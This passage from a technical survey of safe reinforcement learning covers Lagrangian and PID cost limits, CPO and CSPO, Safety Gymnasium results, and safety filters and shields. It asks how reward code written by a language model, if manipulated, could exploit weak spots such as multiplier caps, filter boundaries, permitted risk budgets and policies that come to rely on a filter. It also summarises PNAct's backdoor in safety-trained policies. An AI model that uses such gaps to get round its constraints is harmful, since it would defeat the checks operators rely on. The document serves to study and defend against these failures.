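Short training probably made this worse. Plappert and colleagues trained their pick-and-place policies for 4.75 million steps, more than nine times as many as the students used. The success of the method with a reference policy supports this explanation, since that policy gave the arm some guidance on how to do the task. These explanations suggest that an operator who trains in simulation should let the policy learn the task before the cost takes full effect. On a real robot, that would mean accepting rough movements during the first phase.

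The penalty weight also had a large effect. Pick-and-place success was 27% at c = 0.1 and 3% at c = 10. Sliding success was 47% at c = 0.1, 62% at c = 1 and zero at c = 10. There is no obvious reason for a light penalty to do more damage than one ten times as heavy, so the dip to 47% probably reflects variation between training runs. If so, differences of 10 or 15 points elsewhere in the study mean little, although the fall from 52% to 3% is much too large to dismiss.

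None of the three weights corresponds to a stated level of safety, and even when a level is stated, a fixed weight can miss it. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to assign one class an average probability of at least 70%. Every fixed weight they tried either fell short of that level or overshot it and lost accuracy. With a Lagrange multiplier, they reached it using a wide range of step sizes.

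Generated rewards make the choice harder because their scale changes from one version to the next. *Text2Touch* (2025) reports that a single fixed bonus for success can hamper learning for this reason, so it lets the language model scale both the bonus and a penalty for runs that end early. That may help learning, but it also lets the model control a weight that an operator would not want it to change.

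### An exact cost and a rough one

Osei's cost equals the gap between the sensor reward and the true reward. In the terms of the cart example, the harm is the hidden or abandoned dirt and κ is 1, so a cap on the cost is also a cap on the harm. The students' penalties are a rough stand-in for danger. The students asked the reader to think of the box as fragile, but they acknowledge that they had no realistic measurement of force. An arm could slowly crush the box with small, steady commands and no violations, or move fast through empty air and have many violations without doing damage. Even suddenly opening the fingers adds to the size of the command. With no κ linking violations to harm, a limit on violations would not bound the harm.

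A better measurement can help a lot even if it doesn't make the cost exact. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated arm to take small objects from a person's hand, a task in which some contact is unavoidable. They measured the force on the hand directly and set the limit at 50 newtons. When the arm was rewarded only for reaching the hand, it exceeded the limit in 52% of runs. Adding a term based on the measured force reduced this to 13% without slowing the arm. Giving force a higher weight and adding terms for smooth movement and a gentle approach reduced it to 0.2%. The arm completed the task about 87% of the time, compared with 33% and 56% for two algorithms designed to enforce cost limits. On this task, a well-chosen penalty was therefore the more practical method.

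The force term was still a penalty, so how well it prevented hard contact depended on the rest of the reward. In the version with 13% violations, touching the object earned a bonus of 500, and the force term was 50 minus the force in newtons. A gentle contact at 10 newtons therefore earned 540, and a blow at 100 newtons, twice the permitted force, earned 450. The reward favored the gentle contact, but hitting the hand that hard still earned far more than not reaching it, and the total stayed positive up to 550 newtons. For the physical robot, Mulkana and colleagues also added a safety filter that limits the arm's speed.

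## Safety Gymnasium and walking robots: limits enforced by learning

The cleaning robot and the robot arm trained under fixed-weight penalties, but other researchers have trained policies under actual cost limits. Their results show how closely a learned policy keeps to a limit when nobody has tampered with the reward. These experiments all use simulated robots and hand-written rewards, so they provide evidence about the constraint rather than about generated rewards, as Eureka did.

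### How the multiplier responds to cost

Most of these experiments use a Lagrange multiplier λ, an adjustable penalty weight that combines reward and cost into one quantity, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

In each round, the policy runs for a number of steps. From these, the algorithm estimates the gradients of reward and cost, ∇J_R and ∇J_C. It then updates the policy's parameters θ and the multiplier, with step sizes η and α:

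θ ← θ + η(∇J_R − λ∇J_C)

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d))

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, started the multiplier λ at 1, set α to 0.035 and used rounds of 20,000 steps. If the limit is 25 and the average cost in the first round is 60, the multiplier rises to 1 + 0.035 × 35 = 2.225. If the cost then falls to 40, the multiplier still rises, to 2.75. If the cost falls to 20 in the third round, the multiplier drops only to 2.575. The policy now meets the limit, but the multiplier is still more than twice its starting value, so training keeps pushing the cost down. The multiplier slowly shrinks until it is too weak, and the cost rises above the limit again.

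Such swings are common. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw swings or slow-settling overshoot in most of the environments they tried. They explain that the usual update reacts only to the accumulated excess of past rounds. Their alternative, the PID update, borrows a standard method from control engineering:

λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_C − J_C,previous))

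Here, I is the running total of the excess, which never falls below zero. The K_P term responds immediately to the current excess, and the K_D term responds to rising cost, even when the cost is still below the limit. On tasks with a four-legged robot called Doggo, the K_P term removed most of the swings and the K_D term prevented overshoot.

Neither update guarantees that the policy meets the limit during training. The usual proofs that these methods eventually settle on a permitted policy assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so the policy can exceed the limit for many rounds first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore warns against confusing Lagrangian training with a hard safety filter.

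### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the limit within each policy update. It looks for the parameter change Δθ that solves

maximise gᵀΔθ

subject to J_C(π) − d + bᵀΔθ ≤ 0 and ½ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ δ

The vectors g and b are the gradients of reward and cost. The matrix H measures how strongly a parameter change affects the policy's action probabilities, and δ caps that effect. CPO takes the step with the highest predicted reward among those that stay within δ and are predicted to meet the cost limit. If no step within δ is predicted to meet the limit, CPO takes the permitted step that lowers cost fastest, regardless of reward.

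The prediction can be wrong, because it relies on straight-line approximations and a limited sample of episodes. Even for an idealised version of the update without these errors, Achiam and colleagues proved only an approximate guarantee:

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)²

ε_C is the largest change, up or down, in expected future cost from any state when the new policy chooses the next action and the old policy chooses the rest. The reward does not appear in the formula, which makes it attractive for use with an untrusted reward. But with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the formula allows expected cost to exceed the limit by about 1,400 × ε_C. If no step can cost more than 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so with a limit of 25 the bound is useless once ε_C is above about 0.054.

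CPO did better in practice than this calculation suggests. In one task, a four-legged "ant" earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. Under the usual multiplier, the ant roughly met the limit until about round 350, when it learned to run. Its cost then rose sharply, because the new skill needed a heavier penalty than the multiplier had reached. CPO avoids this delay by computing a new multiplier for every update, and it kept the cost close to the limit.

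On most tasks, Achiam and colleagues also gave the CPO runs a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost and applying the limit to the sum. Starting the ordinary multiplier at 1,000 also kept a simpler robot within the limit, but could greatly reduce the reward.

### The Safety Gymnasium tasks

Most later comparisons use the tasks in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), an extension of OpenAI's Safety Gym. In the navigation tasks, a robot has to reach a goal, press a button, push a box or move in a circle. The simplest robot, Point, can turn and drive forwards or backwards. A robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazardous area, touches a pillar, disturbs a fragile vase or leaves the safe region by crossing a wall. The velocity tasks use walking and running robots that earn more reward for moving faster but incur a cost when they exceed a speed limit.

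The reward and the cost conflict by design, since hazards often lie between the robot and its goal. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), the goal tasks give the robot small rewards for moving closer to the goal and subtract reward when it moves away, so it does not have to find the goal by luck. An episode in the original Safety Gym lasts 1,000 steps. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, a limit of 25 allows 25 unsafe steps per episode.

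### How closely policies meet the limit

Spoor and colleagues tested the usual multiplier update and the PID update on eight of these tasks, with two limits for each. They trained every combination with ten random seeds for 35 million steps. The table gives the average cost over the last 5% of training, with values above the limit in bold.

| Task | Lower limit | Usual update | PID update | Higher limit | Usual update | PID update |
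|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point: circle | 10 | 9.6 | 4.1 | 25 | 19.9 | 23.4 |
| Point: goal | 10 | 9.1 | **27.5** | 25 | **25.5** | **30.8** |
| Point: button | 10 | 7.8 | **15.6** | 25 | **26.7** | 24.9 |
| Point: push | 10 | 8.9 | **10.7** | 25 | **25.4** | 20.4 |
| Hopper | 25 | 24.5 | **26.6** | 400 | 357.8 | 347.5 |
| Walker | 25 | 22.6 | **29.8** | 400 | 381.7 | **417.8** |
| Cheetah | 25 | 22.3 | 16.8 | 400 | 315.4 | 387.0 |
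| Ant | 25 | **27.8** | 18.6 | 400 | 323.5 | 376.7 |

The usual update exceeded the limit in four of the 16 cases, by 11% at most. The PID update exceeded it in seven, and on the goal task its cost was 2.7 times the lower limit. Much of this is probably due to the PID settings. Spoor and colleagues tried only one set of values, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and K_D at zero. At those values, a cost 17 above the limit adds less than 0.002 to the multiplier's integral term in each round, and training lasts only 1,750 rounds.

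Individual runs can also exceed the limit even when the average over ten runs does not. On the button task with a limit of 25, the PID update averaged 24.9 with a standard deviation of 8.4, so some of the ten policies must have been over the limit. This matters because an operator will usually deploy a single policy. Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility of training with a stricter limit than the one that matters.

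They also trained policies with 25 fixed penalty weights between 0.1 and 10, again ten times each. The weight that just met a limit varied widely between tasks and between limits on the same task. Even when they used these results to pick a weight for each limit, the cost was over the limit in seven of the 16 cases and often far below it in the others. The ant's average cost was 506 when the limit was 400.

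### Speed limits for walking robots

Raising the cost limit may add little to a robot's return. Under the usual update, raising the limit for the hopper, a one-legged robot, from 25 to 400 increased its average cost from 24.5 to 357.8, but its return stayed at about 1,683. The walker's return rose by 9% and the cheetah's by 7%. The ant's return fell, perhaps by chance, since its results varied widely between runs.

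For an operator who worries about tampering, a cost limit of 25 is clearly better for the hopper than 400. If each step above the speed limit adds a cost of 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a cost limit of 400 would let a manipulated reward make the robot speed 40% of the time. The higher limit would barely improve the robot's performance under an untampered reward.

### Overshoot and recovery

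A policy whose average cost is within the limit at the end of training may still have spent much of its training above it. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) measured how long policies stay above the limit. They trained policies on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, using five seeds and 10 million steps per run.

Their algorithm, CSPO, adds a temporary extra penalty whenever the cost is over the limit. The effective multiplier is

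λ + α_c max(0, J_C − d)/‖∇J_C‖²

where α_c, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the algorithm tries to remove the excess. Dividing by the squared size of the cost gradient makes the correction gentler where a small change to the policy has a large effect on cost. The extra term disappears once the policy meets the limit, so it does not change which policy is best.

CSPO's final cost was below the limit of 25 on all nine tasks, ranging from 4.8 to 24.5. PPO with the usual multiplier exceeded the limit on four tasks, with a highest cost of 30.5. CPO exceeded it on at least four tasks, despite its guarantee, and reached 33.3 on a task in which a simulated car presses buttons.

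CSPO also recovered faster in most comparisons. When the Point robot's cost went over the limit on the goal task, CSPO brought it back in an average of 3.1 rounds, against 7.1 with the usual multiplier. For the ant, the averages were 5.2 and 14.0 rounds, but both methods had about 122 violations per run of 500 rounds. CSPO's final average cost for the ant was within the limit, at 24.5, but a policy saved at an arbitrary round could easily exceed it. The operator needs to measure the saved policy's cost on new episodes.

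### Limits in a video game

In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) tested limits on agents that receive only camera images. They built six tasks with the engine of the video game Doom, each at three levels of difficulty. In one, the agent climbs down into a cave and incurs a cost for damage from falls. In another, it jumps between platforms above lava. Each task has its own limit, and the researchers trained each method in five runs of 500 million steps.

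Only the PID update consistently met the limits, and it also earned the highest reward most often. PPO with the usual multiplier stayed close to the limits but swung above and below them, and it often earned the lowest rewards. Sauté RL, which adds the remaining budget to the state, and P3O, a penalty method, exceeded the limit on several tasks. On the easiest level of a task where the agent collects health items and avoids poison, the average cost was 52.4 with no limit, 9.2 with Sauté RL, 5.3 with the usual multiplier and 4.9 with the PID update.

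The good result for the PID update contrasts with its seven failures in Spoor and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different tasks and probably different settings, so neither shows that one update is better in general. An operator can't assume that an algorithm that met the limit in one study will meet it on a new task with a new reward.

On the hardest levels, some policies stayed within the limit by doing very little. Tomilin and colleagues got better results by dividing the same amount of training among the three levels, from easy to hard. On the poison task, this raised the PID policy's reward from 6.7 to 18.8, while its cost rose from 3.9 to 4.9. The order of training affected how well the policy could do its task safely, as it did for the simulated arms that learned to grasp before the penalties were introduced.

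### What a changed reward does to the algorithms

A literature search found no experiment that varies a language-model-written reward under a fixed cost limit. The closest evidence is Stooke and colleagues' test with rescaled rewards. The rest of this argument is reasoning from the update rules.

For a small enough policy step, the usual update lowers cost only if

λ > (∇J_R · ∇J_C)/‖∇J_C‖²

The right-hand side is Fan and colleagues' rate of reward per unit of extra cost. This threshold grows in proportion to the reward. It also rises if the reward stays the same size overall but gives more weight to the costly behaviour.

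As with the warehouse cart, the multiplier takes longer to reach a higher threshold. With Spoor and colleagues' step size, a limit of 25 and a cost that stays at 60, λ rises by 1.225 per round. Starting from 0, it passes 100 after 82 rounds, or about 1.6 million steps, which is practical in simulation. Passing 10,000 would take more than 8,000 rounds, several times as many as their training runs had.

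Stooke and colleagues' correction removes most of this problem by giving the two gradients the same length. The condition for lowering cost then becomes

λ > cos φ

where φ is the angle between the gradients. A cosine never exceeds 1, so any multiplier above 1 pushes cost down, however large or steep the reward is. This holds exactly only for small steps with accurate gradients, and real training has neither. Still, it explains why the correction worked so well in Stooke and colleagues' test. Spoor and colleagues used the same correction in every run, so their results say little about how an uncorrected system would cope with a badly scaled reward.

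CPO should also be insensitive to the reward's scale. Multiplying g by any positive number leaves the best Δθ unchanged, because g appears only in the quantity to be maximised. A reward that favours a different behaviour changes the step, but CPO still rejects any step it predicts will exceed the limit.

CSPO's extra penalty is more sensitive to the scale of the reward. Belouadah and colleagues proved that a small step lowers the cost when the cost exceeds its limit by more than roughly G_R G_C/α_c, where G_R and G_C are upper bounds on the sizes of the reward and cost gradients. Making the reward ten times as large therefore raises this threshold tenfold. A step may well lower the cost even when the excess is smaller than the new threshold, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

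A cap on the multiplier can prevent the limit from being enforced. Programmers often add one to keep training stable, and Spoor and colleagues' PID settings included a maximum penalty of 100. The cap is harmless when the gradients are corrected to have equal length. Without that correction, if a reward needed a multiplier of 1,000, λ would stay at 100 and the limit would become a fixed penalty, even though the operator's settings file would still show the original value of d.

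Rewards that change during training are another difficulty. While a policy stays below its limit, the multiplier can fall to zero, so it may be too low when the reward suddenly changes, much as the ant's multiplier was when the ant learned to run. Eureka trains a new policy for each version of the reward, which resets the multiplier. But reward code can also change its own terms during training, as GPT-4o's sumo reward did. If this happened shortly before the end of training, the finished policy could be well over the limit. Freezing the reward for the last part of training and checking the finished policy's cost would guard against this.

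### Backdoored policies

*PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker who controls training can plant a backdoor in a policy trained for safety without needing to change the reward. A chosen arrangement of objects acts as the trigger. In most of the paper's tests on Safety Gymnasium tasks, the average cost was below the limit of 25 without the trigger and above it with the trigger. The reward usually rose as well, so a defence based on detecting a drop in reward would miss the attack.

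This attacker has much more access than someone who can edit only the reward code. Operators face this attack when they outsource training or download a finished policy. Denying the language model access to the cost function and the limit does not help, because the attacker decides how training uses them.

Guo and colleagues also measured policies that nobody had tampered with. The table shows their average costs when three robots had to reach a goal with no trigger present. The last three rows show Lagrangian methods with a cost limit of 25.

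| Method | Car | Point | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 65.8 | 54.8 | 87.9 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 32.2 | 17.7 | 26.7 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 22.6 | 28.2 | 22.2 |
| RCPO | 20.1 | 26.2 | 20.4 |

All three methods that used a limit cut the average cost by more than 40% compared with plain PPO on the same robot. But four of their nine averages were still above the limit of 25, and each method exceeded it on at least one robot.

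The costs of single episodes varied far more than the averages. For the ant trained by PPO with a multiplier, Guo and colleagues give an average cost of 26.7 with a spread of 82.4. If that spread is a standard deviation, as it appears to be, at least one episode must have had a cost of about 280, more than 11 times the limit. So much variation in a policy without a backdoor makes it hard to recognise a backdoor from a few bad episodes. Averaging the cost over many episodes won't reveal one either, unless the trigger happens to appear during the test.

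## Safety filters: checking every action

A limit on expected cost allows some runs to go badly as long as the average cost is low enough. A safety filter instead checks each action just before the machine carries it out. None of the experiments in this section used a generated or manipulated reward, and some used no reward at all, so they are evidence only about the filters themselves.

### A robot near a wall

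At every step, the policy proposes an action, and the filter uses a model of the machine and its surroundings to predict the result. If the action is safe, it goes through unchanged; if not, the filter substitutes a safe one, usually the closest to the proposal. The filter also has to look ahead, because an action that does no harm now can make a collision unavoidable two seconds later.

Many filters do this with a control barrier function, h, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, give the general condition on h. In its simplest form, it is

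dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Well inside the safe region, h may fall quickly. At the boundary, where h = 0, it may not fall at all, so a machine that starts in a safe state stays in one.

Suppose a robot is x metres from a wall, approaches it at speed u and must stay at least 0.5 metres away. Then h = x − 0.5 and dh/dt = −u, and the condition becomes

u ≤ α(x − 0.5)

With α = 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 1.5 metres per second when it is 2 metres from the wall, and up to 0.1 metres per second at 0.6 metres. If the policy outputs 1 metre per second at both distances, the filter allows it at 2 metres and reduces it to 0.1 metres per second at 0.6 metres.

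A larger α lets the robot slow down later. With α = 5, it could approach at 7.5 metres per second from 2 metres away. A robot that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs more than 9 metres to stop from that speed, so it would hit the wall. The formula assumes the robot can change speed instantly, so the engineer has to choose α, or include speed in h, to suit the real brakes.

When the robot can also move sideways, the filter needs to correct only part of the motion. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use the formula

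v_safe = v + (b − a·v) a/‖a‖², if a·v < b

where v is the proposed velocity, a is the gradient of h and b = −αh. If a·v is at least b, the velocity stays as it is. A robot 0.6 metres from the wall that asks for 1 metre per second towards it and 1 along it gets 0.1 towards it and 1 along it.

None of these formulas contains the reward, so a manipulated reward cannot raise the speed limit, and no multiplier has to grow to offset a large reward.

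### What a manipulated reward can still do

A robot that stands still always satisfies the wall condition. If a manipulated reward is higher near a fire door, the robot can stop 0.5 metres from the door and stay there, blocking the way out. If the condition applies to people instead of walls, the robot can follow somebody all day at exactly the minimum distance. It can also do anything that h doesn't constrain, such as dropping the glasses it carries.

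A robot can get stuck at the boundary even without an attacker. Reis and colleagues simulated a controller that steers a robot towards a target while a barrier condition keeps it out of a circular obstacle. From some starting points, the robot stopped permanently on the side of the obstacle away from the target. The controller was minimising a measure of distance to the target that counted sideways error six times as heavily as forward error, so any move around the obstacle at first increased that measure. They fixed this by letting the controller rotate the distance measure near the obstacle. An attacker who writes the reward could try to cause the same result by giving the boundary the highest reward.

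The operator can add a second barrier to keep the robot out of doorways. But somebody has to think of each such condition in advance, as with the camera on the footpath in the cart example.

### Hard budgets and small probabilities

Some tasks require a little harm or risk, so a filter that forbids all of it would make them impossible. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, allow a fixed number of damaging events per run and require the policy to stay within that number with probability 1. They calculate k*(s, a), the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can safely take action a in state s:

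k*(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ D(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′) ]

Here D is 1 if the move from s to s′ can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The agent may take the action only if its remaining budget is at least k*. The calculation depends on what can happen in the environment and never uses the reward.

The warehouse cart has ten near misses on each trip along route B, so k* for B is 10. A hard limit of 2 per trip rules out B completely, whereas an average limit of 2 let a manipulated reward send 20% of trips that way. But deliveries to the packing benches also need a limit of 10. If the operator raises the hard limit to 10 for these deliveries, a manipulated reward can make the cart take B on every trip. The operator would again need separate limits for bench deliveries and other trips.

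Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Their filter, called a shield, first calculates the lowest achievable risk from every state. It then gives the agent a risk allowance, which the agent divides among the states its next move could lead to. Suppose the allowance is 0.05, and a move has a 10% chance of leading to a state where the lowest achievable risk is 0.3. The move uses at least 0.03 of the allowance, so the shield permits it. If the risk in that state were 0.6, the move would use at least 0.06, and the agent could take it only as part of a random mix with safer moves.

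Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on a data-buffer task, four grid worlds and a version of Pacman, with risk limits from 0.1% to 5%. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every test. CPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier also seemed to learn the constraint, but they earned much less reward. The shield had an advantage in this comparison because it was given the probabilities that matter for safety, while the other two methods had to learn from experience. In Pacman, the calculation covered more than 100,000 states even though it left out the coins, and a warehouse full of people would be much harder to describe this way.

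An attacker can also exploit the permitted risk. With a limit of 5%, a manipulated reward could send the agent onto a bomb in one run out of 20.

### Does filtering reduce the best achievable reward?

Engineers often assume that a filter makes a policy worse at its task. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that it need not. If training behind a filter produces a policy within ε of the best return possible there, the same policy and filter together come within ε of the best return that any completely safe policy can achieve. The proof assumes that:

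- the filter is perfect, meaning that it blocks every action that could leave the largest set of states from which the machine can stay safe forever, and leaves all other actions unchanged
- every training run starts inside that set
- the reward is bounded, and the reward, the filter and the behaviour of the environment do not change over time
- the operator keeps the same filter in place after training.

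A perfect filter never alters the actions of a completely safe policy, so such a policy gets the same return with or without the filter. The filter makes any other policy safe by correcting its actions. The best return achievable with the filter therefore equals the best return of any safe policy.

The theorem compares the policy only with other safe policies, so an unsafe policy might still earn more reward. It also applies if an attacker manipulates the reward, in which case training finds the best safe way to do what the attacker wants. If generated code changes its own reward terms during training, the performance result no longer applies, but a perfect filter still keeps the machine safe.

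Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium. The first simulated each proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could reach a safe stop. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The second used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than CPO or an ordinary algorithm without a filter. Policies trained with either filter matched or exceeded the final returns of CPO and the unfiltered algorithm.

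A filter that is too strict reduces the agent's reward. *RECREG* (2026) describes a shield that learns a backup policy together with the region from which that policy can keep the machine safe. While the backup policy is still poor, this region is too small, so the shield blocks actions that would have been safe.

An operator can build one filter and reuse it for every reward that a system like Eureka tries, as long as the machine, its surroundings and the definition of failure stay the same.

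### Policies that come to rely on the filter

An operator can use a filter during training, after deployment or both. If the filter is used only after deployment, the policy hasn't learned to work with it and may keep proposing forbidden actions that the filter keeps correcting, which makes the machine jerk back and forth. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) found that a small drone followed its path poorly when they added a filter to a policy trained without one. The drone flew more smoothly and accurately when the policy had been trained with the filter.

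Training with a filter creates a different problem if somebody later removes it. When the robot is 0.6 metres from the wall, proposals of 0.1 and 3 metres per second both result in a speed of 0.1 and earn the same reward, so the reward does not train the policy to slow down. Without the filter, a proposal of 3 metres per second sends the robot into the wall.

Yang and colleagues measured this in a simulated task where an agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They trained some policies with a filter, some with a penalty for unsafe proposals, and some with both. The table shows how often each policy succeeded in 1,000 random test environments.

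| Training | Success with filter at deployment | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | not reported | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only a filter did worse when the filter was removed than a policy that had never had any protection. Anyone who can switch off such a filter can therefore do more damage than if the operator had never used one. The penalty, which grew with how far a proposed action broke the barrier condition and with the size of the filter's correction, removed most of the policy's dependence on the filter.

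Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, with both the filter and the penalty, then ran it without the filter. The physical robot walked around obstacles even when its speed command would have made it hit them. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, where a robot trained without the barrier terms caught its feet and stumbled. This shows that a policy can learn to override a bad command, although this one was trained with a sound reward.

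A manipulated reward function could give a large enough reward for hitting obstacles to outweigh any penalty. The filter would still prevent collisions during training, but the policy could learn to keep attempting them. The operator therefore needs the filter after deployment as well. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same filter in both phases so that the policy learns tactics that need few corrections.

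The filter's corrections could also help reveal tampering. If they suddenly become more frequent after the reward changes, the new reward may favour dangerous behaviour. However, infrequent corrections are only weak evidence that the reward is safe, because a policy can learn to stay just inside the filter's boundary.

### Filters that learn what is dangerous

An engineer can easily write down h for a wall, but not for a four-legged robot that is about to lose its balance. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained several neural networks to predict whether such a robot would stay up for the next half second. Their shield changes the proposed action by

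(shortfall × a)/(‖a‖² + σ²/λ)

Here a is the direction in which changing the action raises predicted safety fastest, and the shortfall is how far the proposed action is from meeting the safety condition. The networks' disagreement is σ, and λ is a fixed weight. The shield makes the full correction when the networks agree (σ = 0) and half of it when σ²/λ equals ‖a‖². It therefore makes a smaller part of the correction when the networks disagree more, although it partly compensates by giving more weight to the networks that predict lower safety.

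In simulation, Ju and colleagues pushed the shielded robot or added noise to its actions. It stayed upright more often than a robot with no shield or one whose shield used a learned barrier function. Looking a full second ahead tended to give worse results than looking half a second ahead, because the predictions were harder to learn and the shield became too cautious.

Ju and colleagues reduced the mismatch between policy and shield by adding a term that keeps the policy's proposed actions close to the shield's corrected ones. This term is part of the training algorithm rather than the reward, so generated reward code could not leave it out.

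The networks themselves are less independent of the reward because they learn while the policy trains, from the situations it reaches and the moments when its runs end. A manipulated reward could steer the policy away from situations that the shield needs to learn about. Generated code that can end a run could also corrupt the examples of failure. The operator would have to train such a shield separately and then freeze it to make it a fixed constraint.

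### LA-RL: a language model that chooses the lane

*LA-RL*, by Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), combines a language model with a safety layer for simulated highway driving. The language model reads a description of the traffic and chooses one of three actions: move left, stay in lane or move right. It does not write the reward, the barrier conditions or the steering commands. The model is SmolLM2, a small model with 135 million parameters, and reinforcement learning adjusts its final layer. The researchers wrote the reward, which covers speed, overtaking, lane changes, collisions and distance from other vehicles.

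A separate planner turns the chosen lane into acceleration and steering. It plans ten steps (two seconds) ahead and applies barrier conditions to the distances from other cars. It can relax these conditions through slack variables (unrelated to the unused part of a cost limit), but its objective penalizes doing so. The barrier conditions are therefore closer to penalties than to hard limits, despite the "safety guarantees" in the paper's title.

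LA-RL completed 100% of its one-minute drives in light traffic, 98% in medium traffic and 84% in dense traffic. The other 16% of drives in dense traffic ended in a collision or with a planning problem that had no solution. Of the six other systems, the best completed 94% in light traffic, 24% in medium and 7% in dense. Two of the six had planners that could not relax their conditions, and neither completed more than 10% of its drives in medium or dense traffic. Shu and colleagues attribute this partly to situations in which no plan satisfied every condition, for which a strict filter needs a fallback.

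In a separate test on four lanes, lowering the penalty for relaxing the conditions reduced LA-RL's success rate from 97.5% to 90%. The percentages suggest 40 drives per setting, so the difference would be only three drives. Shu and colleagues do not report a version without the planner, so it is unclear how much of LA-RL's success comes from the barrier conditions.

Dividing the work between the model and the planner is still useful. A manipulated prompt could make the model choose a bad lane, but the planner would still try to keep its distance from other cars. An attacker who could change the penalty for relaxing the conditions would be much more dangerous.

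### When the model or the sensors are wrong

The main objection to filters is that they are only as good as the model and sensors they rely on. Borquez and Fisac tested this with a simulated racing car in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026). Their filter lets the safety margin h shrink by at most a fraction γ per step, and it assumes a dry track. On a dry track, the car crashed in 45 of 60 laps without the filter and in none with it. Borquez and Fisac then cut the friction from 1.05 to 0.6 but left the filter's dry-track assumption unchanged. With γ = 0.55, the car crashed in 10 of 60 laps. With γ = 0.08, it completed all 60.

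A wide margin can therefore make up for a wrong model, though in this case it added about one second to each 30-second lap on the dry track. Borquez and Fisac reduced this delay by adjusting γ according to how familiar the policy's observations were. The adjusted filter also completed every lap on the slippery track, half a second faster than the cautious one. It became cautious at sharp corners because the policy had not trained on them. Low friction mattered most at those same corners, so this caution helped even though the filter could not detect the loss of grip.

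That method could fail badly with a manipulated reward. If the reward leads the car into dangerous corners throughout training, those corners become familiar, and the filter relaxes where it should be strict. A fixed wide margin is slower, but the reward can't change it.

Sensor errors can be just as damaging. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) studied filters for simulated robot arms whose policies turn camera images and written instructions into movements. When a proposed movement looked unsafe, the filter simulated 15 alternatives from the same policy and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations. If all were unsafe, it could lift the arm instead. With an exact copy of the simulator as its model, the filter raised one policy's share of safe episodes from 70.5% to 94% on a set of longer tasks.

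Bolla then added errors to the object positions that the filter received. A median error of about 3 millimetres removed 70% of the safety gain on one set of tasks and 34% on another. Learned models could often recognise a dangerous situation but were barely better than chance at picking out the safe movements within it. The exact filter was also too slow for real use, because it took 5 to 8 seconds to compare alternatives and the robot needed a new decision every quarter of a second.

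An operator can allow for sensor error by assuming the largest possible error. If the wall sensor may overestimate the distance by up to 0.2 metres, the condition becomes u ≤ α(x − 0.7), where x is now the measured distance. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) applies the same idea to small drones with unreliable satellite navigation. Its filter gives the policy a worst-case view of nearby traffic, which makes flights safer but can make them slower.

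Another remedy is to keep updating the filter while the machine works. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) reports that on a transport task, 57.8% of runs were safe without a filter. A learned filter that stayed fixed after training lowered this to 18.2%, while one that adapted to the current policy and conditions raised it to 80.2%.

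A filter that adapts to the policy also adapts to any behavior the policy learned from a manipulated reward. An operator who doesn't trust the reward could let the filter update only its model of the physical world, including its estimate of floor friction, and keep the definition of harm and the required safety margin fixed. The policy would still influence that model, because the data would come from the places the policy visits.

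## Systems in which the language model writes the cost as well

The cost limits and safety filters described so far depend on a person to define harm in code. Some researchers have a language model write that definition too. None of their experiments included an attacker, so they measured how well generated costs work only when nobody tampers with the text. The effects of poisoned text must be inferred from each system's design.

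### The case against hand-written costs

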